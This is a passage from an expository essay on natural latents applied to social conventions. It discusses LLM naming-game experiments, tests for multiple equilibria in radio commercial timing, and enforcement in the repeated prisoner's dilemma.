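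The table compares the convention with a constant latent when each of the two observables contains one, three or ten drivers. In all three cases, the convention has zero mediation error and the constant has zero redundancy error.

| Drivers in each observable | Redundancy error of the convention, per observable | Both redundancy errors added | Mediation error of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.286 bits | 0.573 bits | 0.547 bits |
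| 3 | 0.043 bits | 0.085 bits | 0.918 bits |
| 10 | 0.00009 bits | 0.0002 bits | 0.9998 bits |

With one driver on each side of the comparison, the convention has a slightly larger total error than a constant latent, which explains nothing. With three drivers on each side, the convention's total error is less than a tenth of the constant latent's.

Even if drivers err only 1% of the time, grouping them never makes the redundancy exact, because a hundred cars on the left could all be mistakes. Approximate redundancy depends on the probability of such misleading records, which falls exponentially with the number of drivers. At a 5% error rate, each additional driver eventually cuts the remaining uncertainty by more than half.

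### Norms that are matters of degree

A convention about which side to drive on has only two possible values, but many norms concern an amount, such as how much to tip, how close to stand or how severely to punish. An amount is harder to determine exactly from a sample.

Wentworth and Lorell's coin example has both kinds of variable. The majority result of 1,000 flips is two-valued, and a second batch of 1,000 flips leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. The coin's exact bias is continuous, and no finite batch reveals all its digits, so the strict redundancy error, H(latent | observable), is infinite.

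The weaker measure from the discussion of Chicken, I(L; X₂ | X₁), is finite. It is the information that a second batch adds about the latent L for someone who already has the first. After many flips, the observer's beliefs about the bias are close to a bell curve whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of flips. A second batch of the same length doubles the data and so halves the variance, σ². The entropy of a bell curve, in the version used for continuous variables, is ½ log₂(2πeσ²). Halving the variance therefore reduces it by

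½ log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits

The second batch adds half a bit about the exact bias, whether the batches contain a thousand flips or a billion. The same holds with the batches exchanged, so the two errors add up to 1 bit.

Longer batches do reduce the error relative to the information the batches share. Two batches of 1,000 flips share about 3.9 bits, and making both four times as long adds about 1 shared bit, while the total error for the bias stays at 1 bit. The bias is therefore a much better latent than a constant. The majority result, by contrast, is easy to read from either batch but leaves about 2.9 of the 3.9 shared bits unexplained.

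Norms of degree present the same choice. Suppose two visitors eat at different restaurants in a country where people tip. They will soon agree that tipping is customary, and they can share this coarse fact with almost no loss. But it leaves much of the similarity between the restaurants' tips unexplained. The exact average explains more, but however many meals each visitor records, the other's records would still improve the estimate. It is difficult for a shared word for the norm to be both precise and easy to verify from one sample.

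### Naming games among language models

Experimenters can watch conventions form from scratch in a naming game, in which players meet in pairs and try to choose the same name. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli ran the game with language models in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). Most of their populations had 24 copies of one model, which chose among ten letters. Paired agents each gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt included the agent's own last five interactions but never mentioned a wider population.

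All four models reached consensus. Three did so by the 15th population round, a unit of time that grows with the number of agents. The oldest, Llama 2, took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents also settled on one letter, as did populations with 26 letters to choose from.

Early in a run, one agent's choice is little help in predicting what the others will choose. After consensus, a single choice is enough to identify the established letter, and nothing else links interactions between different pairs. The letter is then close to a natural latent over interactions in that run. If all ten letters were equally likely to win, it would contain 3.3 bits, compared with 1 bit for a side of the road.

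Some letters were more likely to win than others. The table gives the results for a choice between Q and M. All entries are for populations of 24 agents, except Llama 3's tests of committed minorities, which used 48.

| Model | Runs out of 40 that settled on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 40 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
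| Llama 3.1 70B | 40 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 36 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Single agents with no memory showed no significant preference between the letters. For Llama 3.1, Ashery and colleagues traced the bias to the third interaction. An agent returned to M 85% of the time after failing with M and then Q, but returned to Q only 45% of the time after failing with Q and then M. Small asymmetries like this accumulate as agents meet others who already lean towards M.

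A committed agent plays the same letter regardless of its history. The last two columns of the table show how many committed agents it took to overturn an established consensus. The zero means Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any committed agents. In experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%.

Committed agents also add noise, which an observer can reduce by grouping observations of different agents but not by grouping repeated observations of the same agent. Suppose that a fifth of a large population always uses the rival letter and everyone else always uses the established one. Watching one agent leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about which letter is established, however many times that agent plays, while watching ten different agents once each leaves only 0.065 bits.

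Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argued in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that the experiment's results can't be distinguished from models reproducing experiments described in their training data. Ashery and colleagues answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that the strength and direction of the bias vary from model to model, which leakage alone would not explain. They had also found biased consensus when the names were random six-character strings. Knowledge of the game might help agents coordinate, but it would not determine which of two random strings they choose.

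A more specific worry is that the agents hardly need to interact, because copies of one model already favor the same names. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested this with twelve open-weight models. Ten usually formed conventions and two never did under the standard conditions, in which every agent saw the names in the same order. When eight models were each tested with the names shuffled separately for each agent, seven still converged in every run but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long, and the eighth failed to converge in one run out of three. Bin Tareaf concludes that a shared preference among the names explains much of the agreement, and that agents do negotiate once the shared order is gone. To the extent that the preference decides the outcome, an observer who knows it can predict the convention before anyone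 plays, and learns little from the interactions.

These populations were well mixed, so any agent could meet any other. Conventions may be less uniform when agents meet only their neighbors. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, placed 16 agents on networks in which each had three neighbors. Networks with tight local clusters and longer paths between agents kept more competing conventions than well-connected ones, and a longer memory made them settle into this fragmented state sooner. Such a population may have no single convention to infer. An interaction in one cluster reveals the letter used there, but agents a few links away may use a different one.

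The network also affects how easily a minority can overturn a convention. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,000 to 100,000 agents using choice probabilities extracted from four models. In their most unequal network, with 10,000 agents, the median committed minority needed to overturn a convention was 3% if its members were the best-connected agents, 16% if they were placed at random and 35% if they were the least connected.

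### Separate towns and separate runs

The conclusion changes if each observable is a whole town. Young's model predicts that people within a community will mostly follow the same convention while separate communities follow different ones, a pattern he calls local conformity and global diversity. In his example, the Australian states of New South Wales and Victoria long used different railway gauges, so trains between Sydney and Melbourne had to make a mechanical switch. An observer could learn a state's gauge from one stretch of its track, but may be wrong to assume that the neighboring state uses the same gauge.

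Driving sides fail redundancy in the same way if towns settle them independently, as the two islands did.

Something else may still be redundant. In the experiments with Q and M, separate runs had no contact with each other, but copies of the same model played in all of them. Suppose an observer knows that a model favors one of the two letters, without knowing which. Each run is then evidence about the favored letter, and given that letter the runs are independent. How much one run reveals depends on the strength of the bias:

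- For Llama 3, which settled on M in all 40 runs, one run leaves almost no uncertainty.
- For Llama 2, with 36 runs out of 40, one run leaves about 0.47 bits.
- For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 26 out of 40, one run leaves about 0.93 bits. Two runs share only 0.006 bits, so a constant latent does far better, and each additional run eventually removes only about 5% of the remaining uncertainty.

Larger populations make the bias easier to detect. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) recorded how likely a model was to choose each of two words given each of the 1,365 possible memories of up to five interactions. This let them simulate populations far too large to run directly. Above a threshold size, every run that reached consensus settled on the same word. The threshold was as low as 2 agents for one model and word pair,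 and about 10,000 for another. Above the threshold, the favored word is an exact natural latent over runs that reach consensus, for an observer who doesn't already know which word is favored.

This latent describes how the agents learn, and it applies only across similar populations. Passaro and colleagues found that changing the network did not change the usual winner in 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached consensus. In one of the exceptions, GPT-4o populations of 100,000 always settled on "she" when any agent could meet any other, and always on "he" when each had only four neighbors.

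Changing the model matters more. Given the words "her" and "his", populations of 24 agents based on Qwen or Phi tended to settle on "her", while those based on GPT-4o or Llama tended toward "his". Flint and colleagues note that single agents of all four models began with nearly identical preferences. The favored word may therefore be redundant across runs of one model but not across models.

Payoffs could produce a bias that different kinds of agents share. If the payoffs make one convention harder to leave than the others, then in Young's model every population that plays the game will tend to end up with that convention. But an observer who knows the payoffs and the learning rule could calculate in advance which convention will prevail, so the convention is a constant for that observer.

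Norms about amounts may be more similar across populations than conventions with a few distinct options. Sontuoso (2024), in *Mathematical Frameworks for the Analysis of Norms*, reports a model by Yan, Mathew and Boyd in which people prefer to act like those around them but also have other motives. When the options are discrete, as with a dress code, conformity can keep different local norms stable. When they are continuous, as with the size of a tip, choices converge on a single value that depends on the other motives, regardless of where the population started. Two populations with the same motives would then arrive at the same tip without any contact, although it could not be determined exactly from either population's records.

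## Radio stations and their commercial breaks

Populations that play the same game have the same equilibrium set, whatever their histories. Strangers could therefore share it, which is much less likely for an arbitrary convention. Researchers can test the set against real behavior using records of American music stations, because groups of stations in many cities faced a similar decision every day.

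### Why stations might break together

Listeners who hear a commercial may switch to another station. If every station breaks at the same time, listeners gain nothing by switching, so advertisers would like the breaks to coincide. It is less clear that this suits the stations, which might do better by taking turns. Listeners who can't escape commercials may turn to a CD or the television, and ratings measure a station's average audience, not its audience during commercials.

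*The Strategic Timing of Radio Commercials* (Sweeting, 2009) estimated a model of this game and found that stations want to play their commercials at the same time, although their coordination is far from perfect. The incentive was stronger during rush hours and in smaller markets.

Coordination is difficult partly because programmers have to fit breaks around songs and news, and rivals don't see the running order in advance. Each station therefore knows something its rivals don't, which is whether a break is convenient for it at a particular minute. Economists call this information the station's private signal. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, the version of equilibrium for games with private information, each station makes its best choice given its own signal and how likely each rival is to take a break.

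### A test for more than one equilibrium

Sweeting assumed that stations care equally about all their rivals and play symmetric equilibria. De Paula and Tang (2012), in *Inference of Signs of Interaction Effects in Simultaneous Games With Incomplete Information*, developed a test that needs neither assumption. It also doesn't require a formula for the payoffs or for how markets select an equilibrium.

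Suppose that each station decides whether to run commercials at minute 55 of the hour. A station's gain from doing so is

a + b × (number of rivals that also do so) − private signal

where a is the basic appeal of that minute and b is the effect of each rival. Both may depend on the observed state, such as the hour of the day. If b is positive, stations gain by coinciding. In equilibrium, the probability that station i breaks at minute 55 is

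pᵢ = F(aᵢ + bᵢ × the sum of the rivals' probabilities)

where F(z) is the probability that the private signal is below z. When b is large, these equations can have several solutions. Minute 55 is attractive if the rivals are likely to choose it and unattractive if they aren't, so a market could settle on either pattern.

The test assumes that the stations' private signals are independent given the observed state. Within one equilibrium, each station's choice depends only on its own signal, so the choices are independent too. But if some markets are in an equilibrium where breaks at minute 55 are common and others are in one where they are rare, the choices are correlated when we pool the markets. A station that breaks at minute 55 is more likely to be in the first kind of market, where its rivals are more likely to do the same.

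De Paula and Tang proved that, under their assumptions, such correlation appears if and only if more than one equilibrium is played. The correlation has the same sign as b. If b is positive, a station's probability is higher only in equilibria where its rivals' combined probability is also higher, so the two move together across equilibria.

A working version, de Paula and Tang (2011), gives the details of the radio application. It uses Sweeting's data, which cover four hours of the day on 59 days in 2001, and considers the three stations with the largest audiences in each market. These stations ran commercials at minute 55 about 28% of the time. Each game in the table is one market on one day.

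| Hour | Games | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Noon to 1 pm | 6,534 | 3.86 |
| 4 to 5 pm | 6,562 | 13.51 |
| 5 to 6 pm | 6,536 | 21.35 |
| 9 to 10 pm | 6,520 | 4.23 |

If the choices were independent, the statistic would exceed 7.81 only 5% of the time. The two rush hours therefore show evidence of more than one equilibrium. The correlations were positive, as Sweeting's finding would suggest. When de Paula and Tang also divided the markets into thirds by population, only the smallest markets at rush hour gave significant results, with statistics of 19.06 and 26.07.

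### What the equilibrium set leaves unexplained

The hypothesis that de Paula and Tang tested is the mediation condition, with the stations' choices in one market on one day as the observables. Under this hypothesis, the choices are independent given the game. If the game is the same in every market, its equilibrium set is constant and, as with the drivers, explains none of the dependence between the stations. With two stations, the set fails mediation exactly when more than one of its equilibria is played. The label of the equilibrium being played satisfies mediation, because the choices are independent within each equilibrium.

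Suppose that each of two stations independently takes the early slot with probability 0.8 in half the markets and 0.2 in the other half. The two stations then choose the same slot 68% of the time. Each choice has 1 bit of entropy, and seeing one station's choice leaves 0.904 bits of uncertainty about the other's. The choices therefore have 0.096 bits of dependence for an observer who knows only the equilibrium set, and none for one who also knows the label.

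However, the label is hard to infer from a single choice. One choice by one station leaves 0.722 bits of uncertainty about the label, the same as for one agent in the naming game when a fifth of the population always uses the rival letter. The label's two redundancy errors total 1.444 bits, so a constant latent does much better with only one day of evidence.

Longer records reverse this if each market keeps to one equilibrium. After ten days, the uncertainty is 0.065 bits, while the two stations' records share 0.875 bits that the equilibrium set doesn't explain. Over the 59 days of Sweeting's data, the uncertainty would fall below 0.00001 bits.

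Longer records don't always help when there are three or more players, because one of them may behave identically in every equilibrium. De Paula and Tang constructed a game in which players lose by coinciding, with these two equilibria among its solutions:

| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of acting in the first equilibrium | 0.061 | 0.776 | 0.011 |
| Probability of acting in the second equilibrium | 0.061 | 0.011 | 0.776 |

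Even an unlimited record of player 1's choices gives no information about which equilibrium is being played. The equilibrium label still mediates between all three players, but only the choices of players 2 and 3 reveal it. The radio data don't seem to have this problem, since all three stations varied their strategies at rush hour, according to a follow-up procedure.

### Hidden differences between markets

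Correlated private signals could produce the same pattern without a second equilibrium. For example, if a long news bulletin delays every station's break on the same afternoon, the stations' choices of when to take breaks will be correlated even if every market is in the same equilibrium.

De Paula and Tang checked for this by matching the largest station's choice on one day with the second station's a day earlier and the third station's two days earlier. A shared equilibrium can link these choices if the market keeps to it throughout, but a disturbance that lasts one afternoon can't. The statistics were again significant at rush hour (27.27 and 10.13) but not at the other two hours (2.20 and 1.05).

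This check doesn't rule out lasting differences in payoffs. In some cities, for example, a popular program that starts on the hour might make minute 55 convenient for every station all year. The survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) identifies the absence of such differences as a key restriction of the 2012 test. It also says that in most studies of industries, it is unrealistic to assume researchers observe everything that is common knowledge among the firms.

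The objection would reverse the conclusion about the equilibrium set. Suppose that stations don't affect each other, and that local conditions lead each station to choose the early slot with probability 0.8 in half the markets and 0.2 in the rest. The records would look exactly like those in the earlier example. But the stations in each market would now be playing one of two games, each with a different single equilibrium. Knowing the equilibrium set would therefore explain all the dependence between the stations.

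*Identification of games of incomplete information with multiple equilibria and unobserved heterogeneity* (Aguirregabiria and Mira, 2019) gives conditions under which economists can tell the two explanations apart. One condition is that some observed variable directly affects one firm's profit but not its rivals', which lets economists recover the payoffs behind each pattern of behavior. Two patterns are equilibria of the same game if they imply the same payoffs, and of different games otherwise.

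De Paula and Tang (2020), in *Testable Implications of Multiple Equilibria in Discrete Games with Correlated Types*, extended the matching method to cover separate games whose equilibria are likely to be related. Their example is the joint retirement decisions of married couples in the same area, where local norms may influence which equilibrium each couple reaches. The method still requires private signals to be independent across the matched games. For games played over time, they also proposed a test that allows a hidden payoff variable to persist and change. The test assumes that players never switch equilibria during a game, and infers the number of equilibria from how patterns of behavior multiply as the record gets longer.

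The radio evidence against the equilibrium set therefore depends on whether markets of similar size have the same payoffs at the same hour. The matched comparison makes one-day disturbances a less likely explanation. The argument against the set doesn't depend on the data, because the set can't mediate in any game where players use several equilibria and the label affects more than one player's behavior.

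### Why play reveals only part of the set

If the game varies between markets, the equilibrium set is no longer constant, so it too has to pass the redundancy test. An observer would need to recover the whole set from one market's behavior, but can see only the equilibrium that market is in. Someone who sees everyone driving on the left learns that this is an equilibrium, but not whether driving on the right would be another.

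Econometricians face the same problem when they try to infer payoffs from behavior. *Estimating Discrete Games of Complete Information* (2022) describes a common approach in which an unknown rule selects the outcome from the game's equilibria. An observed outcome therefore rules out every game in which it isn't an equilibrium. If the data rule out some games but leave more than one, the payoffs are partially identified.

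The theory often doesn't specify how players arrive at one equilibrium instead of another, so better measurement doesn't necessarily help. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) distinguishes this problem from missing or imprecise data.

The two radio stations give a simple illustration. Suppose that the private signals follow a logistic distribution, that a and b are the same for both stations, and that each takes the early slot with probability 0.8. Then a and b must satisfy

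a + 0.8b = ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386

This is one equation with two unknowns. One solution is a = 1.386 and b = 0, where the stations ignore each other and 0.8 is the only equilibrium. Another is a = −2.31 and b = 4.62, where the stations gain a lot by taking breaks at the same time. That game has three equilibria, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Among solutions with positive b, the game has a single equilibrium if b is below about 4.46 and more than one if it is above. Even an infinitely long record of this market would be consistent with both kinds of game.

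Pooling markets has limited value. If some markets are in one equilibrium and the rest are in another, we have to estimate five numbers: two probabilities for each of two stations, and the share of markets in the first equilibrium. The pattern of joint choices on a single day gives only three. De Paula and Tang show that, with two players and no further assumptions, the data can't identify the payoffs if the markets are in more than one equilibrium.

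In their 2010 version, de Paula and Tang list the usual responses to multiple equilibria: specify the selection rule, assume that every market uses the same equilibrium, impose conditions under which there is only one, or accept partial identification. The second and third both imply independent choices, so the independence of the stations' choices at midday could mean that the game had one equilibrium then, or that it had several and every market used the same one. The test can't distinguish these cases, although their equilibrium sets differ.

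To measure the resulting redundancy error, suppose that two markets share one of the two games above, with each game equally likely. In the game with three equilibria, each market settles independently on 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability. Each observable is a long record from one market. A record that shows 0.2 identifies the game, but three quarters of records show 0.8, which leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty about which game the markets share. The redundancy error therefore averages 0.689 bits for each market.

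In this arrangement, the equilibrium set satisfies mediation because the markets settle independently once the game is fixed, but its total error is still 1.377 bits. A constant has a total error of only 0.074 bits because that is all the information the two records share.

### When the set could pass

The set of equilibria does better if every possible game has only one equilibrium, because a long record then reveals the whole set. If these equilibria differ between games, the set and the label are the same variable, so they pass or fail together.

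The set can also pass if each observable samples enough of it. In the example above, suppose each observable contains long records from ten markets instead of one. If the game has three equilibria, the chance that all ten markets settle on 0.8 is only about one in a thousand. Each group of markets then leaves about 0.006 bits of uncertainty about the set, while the two groups share about 0.99 bits of information, so the set is a good approximate natural latent.

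That success depends on the observer knowing that only two games are possible. No market in the example plays the middle equilibrium, 0.5, so the observer infers its existence from the theory of the game. If stations adjust to their rivals' recent choices, any small departure from 0.5 tends to grow, so markets are unlikely to stay there.

An observer who could measure payoffs directly wouldn't have to rely on play. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* notes that some researchers have price and quantity data, from which they can estimate demand and costs separately. With complete payoffs, they could calculate every equilibrium, including those no market has used. This is much harder from behavior alone, particularly in repeated games, where patient players may have infinitely many equilibria to choose from.

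## The repeated prisoner's dilemma

The two bidding firms in the first section were playing a prisoner's dilemma, in which a high bid is cooperation and a low bid is defection. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Cooperation depends on how the players would respond to a defection, so this game is a good test of the enforcement scheme.

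### What the folk theorem allows

A player in a long game must weigh payoffs now against payoffs later. A payoff t rounds ahead counts δᵗ times as much as the same payoff now, where the discount factor δ is between 0 and 1. δ can represent impatience, the probability that another round follows, or both. Multiplying the discounted total by 1 − δ gives an average per round, so a payoff of 3 in every round averages 3.

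The folk theorem concerns payoffs that are feasible and individually rational, terms that *Emergence of Locally Suboptimal Behavior in Finitely Repeated Games* (Yang and Rinard, 2023) defines in the standard way. A pair of payoffs is feasible if it is a weighted average of the pairs in the stage game, here (3, 3), (1, 1), (5, 0) and (0, 5). It is individually rational if each player gets at least their security level, the payoff they can guarantee whatever the other player does. The security level here is 1, because constant defection always earns at least 1 and no player can earn more against an opponent who always defects.

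As Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013) state informally in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, any feasible pair of payoffs in which both players get more than their security levels results from some Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game. With discounting, the players must also be patient enough. One player could therefore average almost 4.33 while the other gets barely more than 1.

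The table shows three patterns that players can sustain by answering any departure with permanent defection.

| Pattern | Long-run averages | Smallest δ that sustains it |
|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 3 and 3 | 0.5 |
| The players take turns defecting against a cooperator | 2.5 and 2.5 | 0.25 |
| One always cooperates, the other defects every second round | 1.5 and 4 | 0.84 |

In the second pattern, the player whose turn it is to lose expects 0, 5, 0, 5 and so on, a discounted average of 5δ/(1 + δ). Defecting would give 1 in this and every later round. Following the pattern is at least as good if 5δ ≥ 1 + δ, or δ ≥ 1/4. Taking turns requires less patience than constant cooperation, even though it yields less, because a player who refuses to be exploited gains only 1 in that round.

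The lopsided split is harder to sustain. The disadvantaged player is most tempted to defect in a round when both are due to cooperate. Continuing then gives an average payoff of 3/(1 + δ), while defecting gives 5(1 − δ) + δ. Continuing is better only if δ is at least about 0.84.

The theorem applies to this game only if no round is known to be the last. If both players know that round 100 is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it. Nothing they do in round 99 can then affect round 100, so they defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Yang and Rinard cite this as a textbook result for any stage game with a unique equilibrium payoff for each player.

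Punishing can also hurt the punisher. Halpern and colleagues point out that the basic folk theorem relies on threats that players might not want to carry out, though a version for subgame perfect equilibrium also holds. The threat of permanent defection doesn't have this problem in the prisoner's dilemma, because mutual defection is already an equilibrium of the stage game.

### How much patience each threat needs

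The strategy that answers any defection with permanent defection is called grim trigger. A player who defects against it gets 5 once and at most 1 in every later round. Cooperation is at least as good if

3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + 1 × δ

which gives δ ≥ 1/2.

Tit-for-tat is milder. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Someone who defects once and then returns to cooperation gets 5 followed by 0, where steady cooperation would have given 3 followed by 3. The defection doesn't pay if

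5 ≤ 3 + 3δ

or δ ≥ 2/3. Since tit-for-tat responds only to the last move, the only other plans worth checking are defecting forever, which fails to pay once δ reaches 1/2, and alternating, which again gives 2/3. Two players who both use tit-for-tat are therefore in a Nash equilibrium if and only if δ is at least 2/3.

Tit-for-tat is not subgame perfect, however. After a round of mutual defection, two players following it defect forever and get 1 a round. If δ is 2/3 or more, either player would do better by cooperating once and then returning to tit-for-tat, which gives that player payoffs of 0, 5, 0, 5 and so on, a discounted average of at least 2.

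In a scheme between these two, both players defect for two rounds after any defection and then cooperate again. The defector gains 2 immediately and loses 2 in each of the next two rounds, so the threat deters defection if δ + δ² ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 0.62. Like grim trigger, this scheme is subgame perfect.

### Different schemes, identical play

If δ is 0.9, any of these schemes can keep two players cooperating. As long as nobody deviates, they all produce the same record of play, in which both players cooperate in every round.

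In this example, the observables are the records of two pairs from one population, in which either everyone uses grim trigger or everyone uses tit-for-tat, with equal probability. Both schemes produce unbroken cooperation, so one record of any length leaves the full 1 bit of uncertainty about the scheme, as with the firms' high bids, and redundancy fails completely. Mediation holds, but only because both records are certain in advance and therefore share no information. For the same reason, a constant is an exact natural latent.

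The result depends on treating moves as the observables. If an observer could read each player's complete plan, either plan would be enough to identify the scheme, and the scheme would be an exact natural latent over the plans. Human players rarely publish such plans, and even they usually see only moves.

The folk theorem makes the problem worse by adding more candidates. Any feasible punishment scheme qualifies if it is severe enough, and more schemes qualify as the players become more patient. The theorem does give every pair of equally patient players the same equilibrium set, but because that set doesn't vary, it can't explain why two players match.

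### What mistakes reveal

Real players sometimes defect by accident, and the response shows which scheme is in force. Suppose that each move goes wrong 1% of the time. A ten-round record contains 20 moves, and the probability that none of them is a mistake is

0.99²⁰ = 0.82

Such a record has the same probability under either scheme, so it leaves the observer with the full bit of uncertainty. The redundancy error is therefore at least 0.82 bits. A mistake in the tenth round doesn't help the observer tell the schemes apart either, because neither player has time to respond to it.

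An earlier mistake is informative because the two strategies respond to it differently. If the first player defects by accident, tit-for-tat has that player cooperate in the next round while the second player retaliates, whereas grim trigger has both defect. After accounting for further mistakes that blur this difference, about 0.84 bits remain hidden on average.

Longer records change the result, as they did for drivers and radio stations.

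| Length of each record | Records with no mistake | Redundancy error per record | Information two records share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 rounds | 82% | 0.84 bits | under 0.03 bits |
| 200 rounds | 2% | 0.02 bits | 0.96 bits |

A constant latent is far better than the scheme at ten rounds, but at 200 rounds the scheme is a good approximate natural latent, at least for an observer who considers only two schemes.

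Tit-for-tat is no longer exactly an equilibrium once every history is possible, because it wasn't subgame perfect. Replacing it with the two-round scheme avoids this objection and makes the observer's task harder. That scheme and grim trigger both prescribe two rounds of mutual defection after a mistake, so they differ only from the third round after it. With this replacement, a ten-round record leaves at least 0.87 bits hidden.

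Mistakes also make it harder to tell punishment from ordinary play. Under tit-for-tat, one accidental defection sets off alternating retaliation, in which each player gets 5 one round and 0 the next. An observer who arrives late could mistake this for the turn-taking equilibrium in the first table.

So enforcement is hardest to observe when it works best, because players who rarely deviate give each other few occasions to punish. If the error rate fell from 1% to 0.1%, the observer would need about 2,000 rounds instead of 200 to bring the share of mistake-free records down to 2%. Under grim trigger, cooperation has also already collapsed in the informative records.

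### Beliefs that play never corrects

The players face the same difficulty as the observer. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defines an equilibrium in which each player's strategy is a best response to their beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about play on the equilibrium path. Their beliefs about off-path play may be wrong, and because nobody deviates, the players never see evidence that contradicts those beliefs.

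Two players can therefore cooperate for years, agree about every move either has made, and still disagree about what would happen after a defection. One may expect permanent retaliation and the other a single round of it. They can also cooperate when neither would retaliate at all. Suppose each player would keep cooperating whatever happened but believes that the other uses grim trigger. Given that belief, each is right to cooperate. This is a self-confirming equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, because either player could defect in every round without being punished. An observer who concluded from the cooperation that the players would punish defection would be wrong.

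In many games, the visible outcome matches that of some Nash equilibrium. Here, for example, real grim triggers would also produce constant cooperation. Levine and Fudenberg gave general conditions for such a match in their Theorem 4. Kamada's *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium* (2010) gives a counterexample to the theorem and proves a corrected version with a stronger condition. An important corollary of the original theorem still holds. It covers games with observed deviators, in which players can tell who departed from the equilibrium.

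Knowing the other player's payoffs can remove some false beliefs. Fudenberg and Kamada (2015) describe a refinement, rationalizable self-confirming equilibrium, in which players use this knowledge to predict each other's behavior. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player would then have reason to doubt that the other would keep playing tit-for-tat after mutual defection. But the player could not tell from the payoffs whether the other uses grim trigger or the two-round scheme, since both are credible.

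Experimenting is the more direct remedy, but it has limits even for patient players. *Superstition and Rational Learning* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2006) illustrates these limits with the Code of Hammurabi. Under its second law, an accused man had to jump into the river. If he drowned, the accuser took his house, and if he survived, the accuser was put to death. The law seems to rest on a false belief that the guilty are more likely to drown. Why would people not believe instead that lightning strikes criminals, which would require no accusers?

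In a 2005 draft, the answer depends on who gets to experiment. Patient young people who believe in the lightning try a few crimes, find that it strikes them no more often, and keep committing them. Under the river law, they try a few crimes, suffer for them and stop. An accuser gets to choose only after a crime. Because crimes are rare, learning whether a false accusation is safe has little value, so the accuser never tries one. The false belief survives because it concerns something two steps off the equilibrium path.

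The model covers games in which each player moves at most once, but it suggests a similar division for repeated games. Responses to a defection are one step off the equilibrium path, and patient players may test them. Responses to someone who fails to punish a defection are two steps off, and false beliefs about them could last much longer. An observer relying on the players' experiments would learn how players respond to a defection well before learning how they respond to a failure to punish one.

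Some experiments also have to be coordinated, which makes them rarer still. *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) gives an example in which two countries grant monopolies to attract a foreign investor. Occasionally one refuses, the investor moves everything to the other, and economists conclude that refusing reduces a country's welfare to 0, compared with an average of 3.3 for granting a monopoly. If both refused, the investor would stay in both and welfare would be 4 in each. But even if each country independently refused 10% of the time, both would refuse at once only 1% of the time.

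### Agreement about what is seen

The theorem on translation assumes that two observers assign the same probabilities to the observables. In the case without mistakes, an observer who is certain of grim trigger and one who is certain of tit-for-tat meet this condition, because both predict unbroken cooperation. But the theorem then guarantees only that they can translate a constant. If we add the players' hypothetical responses to the observables, enforcement can explain those responses, but the observers assign them different probabilities, so the theorem doesn't apply.

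When players sometimes make mistakes, the two observers' predictions differ only on the minority of records in which someone errs and others respond. A common measure of the distance between two sets of predictions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average evidence in bits that data drawn from one would provide against the other. Over a ten-round record with 1% mistakes, the observer certain of tit-for-tat is about 1.2 bits away from the one certain of grim trigger. A small distance does not guarantee similar natural latents.

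*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a counterexample. Let X₁ and X₂ each consist of a million bits. In one world, X₁ is random and X₂ is a copy of it, while in the other, the two are random and independent. The first observer assigns a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ to the independent world and the rest to the copying world. The second observer does the reverse. About 50 bits of evidence would turn either observer's predictions into the other's, which is little compared with the two million bits they describe.

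Yet X₁ is a natural latent for the first observer. It mediates exactly, and its only error is a redundancy error of about a billionth of a bit with respect to X₂. For the second observer, a constant is a natural latent with an equally small mediation error. X₁ contains a million bits about the observables, while the constant contains none.

Beliefs about enforcement could have this structure. Two observers might both think it possible that a group punishes according to one long, detailed code, or that its members punish as they please, but disagree about which is the rare exception. The observer who thinks the code is likely needs a latent as long as the code to explain why punishments match, while the one who thinks it is rare needs almost nothing.

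The post also offers a partial repair, in which an observer constructs a latent by resampling. The observer holds X₂ fixed and draws a new X₁ from its distribution given X₂, then does the same with the roles exchanged. In the example, the first observer's resampled latent usually contains the shared million bits and the second's is usually noise, but each has a small chance of being the other kind. The two latents still differ by about a million bits in content, but the observers now nearly agree about what any particular value of the latent would imply, with an expected difference of about 100 bits.

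The two observers of punishment would then roughly agree on what follows if a given code is in force, but disagree about how likely it is to be in force. This agreement is useful, though weaker than sharing a latent. A later addition to the post proves a bound for the general case, but the bound gets worse as the number of variables grows, so it is most useful when there are few observables. Some commenters doubted that any repair was needed, arguing that a short but decisive piece of evidence should sometimes change how people divide the world into categories.

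### Inferring strategies in the laboratory

Experimenters can create an open horizon by ending the game with some probability after each round. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pools 157,170 choices by 2,415 subjects from 15 papers that used this method or one-shot games for comparison. Its regressions account for the gain from defecting against a cooperator, the loss from cooperating with a defector, and δ.

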